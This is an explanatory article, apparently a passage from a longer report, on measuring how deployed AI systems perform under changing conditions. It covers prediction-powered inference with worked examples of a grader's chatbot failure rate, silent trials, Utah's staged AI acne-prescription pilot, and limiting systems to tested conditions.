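- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, blame the weakness of earlier methods on their use of the system's own outputs alone. They add a second opinion from a large general-purpose model, which improved the estimates consistently. This presumably helps less when both models make the same mistakes.

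*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied label-free estimation methods under strong assumptions about where the change in the data comes from. In practice, several things may change together. For example, a fleet may move to darker roads in the same month that some of its cameras develop a fault. A label-free estimate is a sensible way to decide which depot's images to label first, but it is weak evidence for approving a release.

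### Simulation

Developers who simulate the missing conditions already know the correct labels. If they added artificial snow to their 950 daytime images, the labels would stay the same. But they would have to assume that artificial snow reduces the system's accuracy about as much as real snow does, and they could confirm that only by testing on real snow images.

They could get some indirect evidence by simulating a condition they have already measured. For example, they could darken the daytime images and compare the error rate with the 20% they found on real night images. If the system misread only 5% of the darkened images, they would have little reason to trust the snow that the same software simulates. The simulation also has to reproduce the rest of the system accurately, because the largest errors came mostly from flaws in the simulated environment when OpenAI replayed past conversations.

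*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes another use of simulation, in which developers create many shifts at design time and train a second model to predict how well the system will perform. Garg and colleagues caution that choosing useful shifts to simulate takes a lot of advance knowledge, which developers may not have.

### A small random sample, with help from a grader

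Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen operational inputs lets us estimate the error rate without assuming what kind of shift has occurred. If the system misread 50 of 500 images from the lorries, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would be about 8% to 13%. This estimate holds even if the correct answers have changed, provided the new labels are right and the sample comes from the whole period of interest.

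When labels are expensive, developers can get more precise estimates from a small labelled sample by combining it with a model's predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with confidence intervals that are valid however bad the predictions are.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot breaks a rule. An automated grader checks 10,000 replies and finds failures in 4.0%. The company then draws another 500 replies at random from the same traffic, and both people and the grader check them. People find 35 failures (7.0%) and the grader finds 22 (4.4%). The grader's rate was 2.6 percentage points too low in the audit, so the company adds 2.6 points to the grader's result on the large sample:

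*4.0% + (7.0% − 4.4%) = 6.6%*

The interval around this estimate depends on how often people and the grader agree about individual replies. Suppose people and the grader both marked the same 18 replies in the audit as failures, so the grader missed 17 failures and raised 4 false alarms.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 10,500 verdicts as if they were correct | 4.1% | 3.8% to 4.5% |
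| Use only the people's verdicts | 7.0% | 4.8% to 9.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.6% | 4.8% to 8.4% |

The first method gives by far the narrowest interval, but the interval is wrong because the method treats predicted answers as real ones, which Kulynych and colleagues warn against. Prediction-powered inference narrows the valid interval by about as much as having people check another 250 replies.

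A worse grader could make the result less precise. If only five of the failures had been the same, the interval would have been wider than with the people's verdicts alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that deals with this by multiplying both of the grader's rates by an adjustable number, λ:

*estimate = λ × 4.0% + (7.0% − λ × 4.4%)*

With λ = 1 this is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. With a well-chosen λ, using the grader doesn't make the estimate less precise. Here the best value is about 0.75, which gives 6.7%.

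The audit must be random because the company uses the grader's mistakes in the 500 replies to correct the grader's result on the other 10,000. If people checked only replies that the grader had flagged, they would find its false alarms but none of the failures it missed. They would confirm about 18 of every 22 flags, which would lower the estimate from 4.0% to 3.3%, half the corrected figure. An audit of a single quiet week could also mislead them. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) explains that if the labelled and unlabelled examples come from different distributions, someone has to reweight them, usually with estimated weights. The company can still oversample flagged replies if it weights the results accordingly.

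### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a system runs on live inputs and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Researchers later compare the outputs with what happened.

*The silent trial* reports on a model meant to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the children's age distribution, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format all differed from those in the development data. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

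Silent trials take the least work when somebody records the correct answers anyway. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at a London children's hospital predicted on admission how long each of 1,052 patients would stay. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians for six months and compared them with the actual stays. The lorry fleet has no such records, so its engineers would still have to label a sample of images.

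Hiding the outputs also stops them from influencing the ground truth, as Epic's visible sepsis alerts may have done. But a silent trial therefore can't show how people will respond to the system. *TRIAGE* recommends separate studies of whether the system improves clinicians' decisions, since they may come to ignore its alerts or rely on it too much. Silent trials are also less suited to agents, because if nobody carries out an agent's first action, the situation in which it would take its second never arises.

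### Staged release in Utah

In a staged release, people do act on the outputs, but under supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates. Utah began a one-year pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit.

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
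| Up to the 500th | Review every prescription afterwards |
| Later patients | Review a sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the sample as weekly, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to move to the next stage, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops" (patients who shouldn't get the drug).

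These are sensible conditions, but 100 patients can't provide much evidence that the app meets them. If physicians agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement would be about 89% to 98%. The evidence on hard stops depends on how many patients needed one. If ten did and the app caught them all, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients, by the zero-failure calculation used for the road-sign tests. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500.

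KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser as saying that it had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. The pilot can show whether this agreement holds for live patients in Utah. But a physician's agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and a physician who sees the app's choice first may be more inclined to agree with it. The weekly check-ins with patients could provide better evidence of whether the treatments work.

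Staged release assumes that early users resemble later ones. A road-sign reader released to ten lorries in June could pass every stage before the first snowfall. Staged release also assumes that someone will hold the system back until the evidence is good enough. Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows some sign of that. After about three months it was still in its first stage, with a clinician authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, and much of its information came from Doctronic's own monthly reports.

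### Restricting use to tested conditions

Developers can also limit a system to conditions they have tested it in, which brings Q closer to P. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla's app is only for adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. If the app's confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, it refers the patient to a physician, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

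A restriction is only as reliable as the method for detecting when it applies. Patients can tell the app their age and whether they are pregnant, which works if they answer truthfully. But the app estimates the severity of their acne from photographs. If it misclassifies a severe case as moderate, it will also fail to detect that the patient is outside its limits. Its confidence score may not be a reliable safeguard either, since models can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

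The fleet's developers could switch the road-sign reader off in snow. They would have to test the snow detector on real snow images, but these would be fairly cheap to label because nobody would need to record what the signs showed. Suppose the detector recognises 90% of snow images and wrongly switches the reader off for 2% of the others. Undetected snow would then make up 0.5% of all images, so it could add at most half a percentage point to the share of signs misread, compared with five points without a detector. The reader would be off for 6.4% of images. The snow images in this test must also be representative, because a detector that recognises a white landscape might miss a thin layer of snow on the sign. A thermometer or a weather service would provide a check that doesn't depend on the camera.

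Such detectors don't help with conditions nobody thought to list, such as a dirty lens. Strict limits can also exclude much of the work the system was built to do. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using a silent trial to measure how often a model encounters patients it doesn't support. A road-sign reader restricted to daylight without snow would be off for 43% of the fleet's images. Drivers would have to read those signs themselves, so the developers would also need to test whether drivers notice when the reader switches off.
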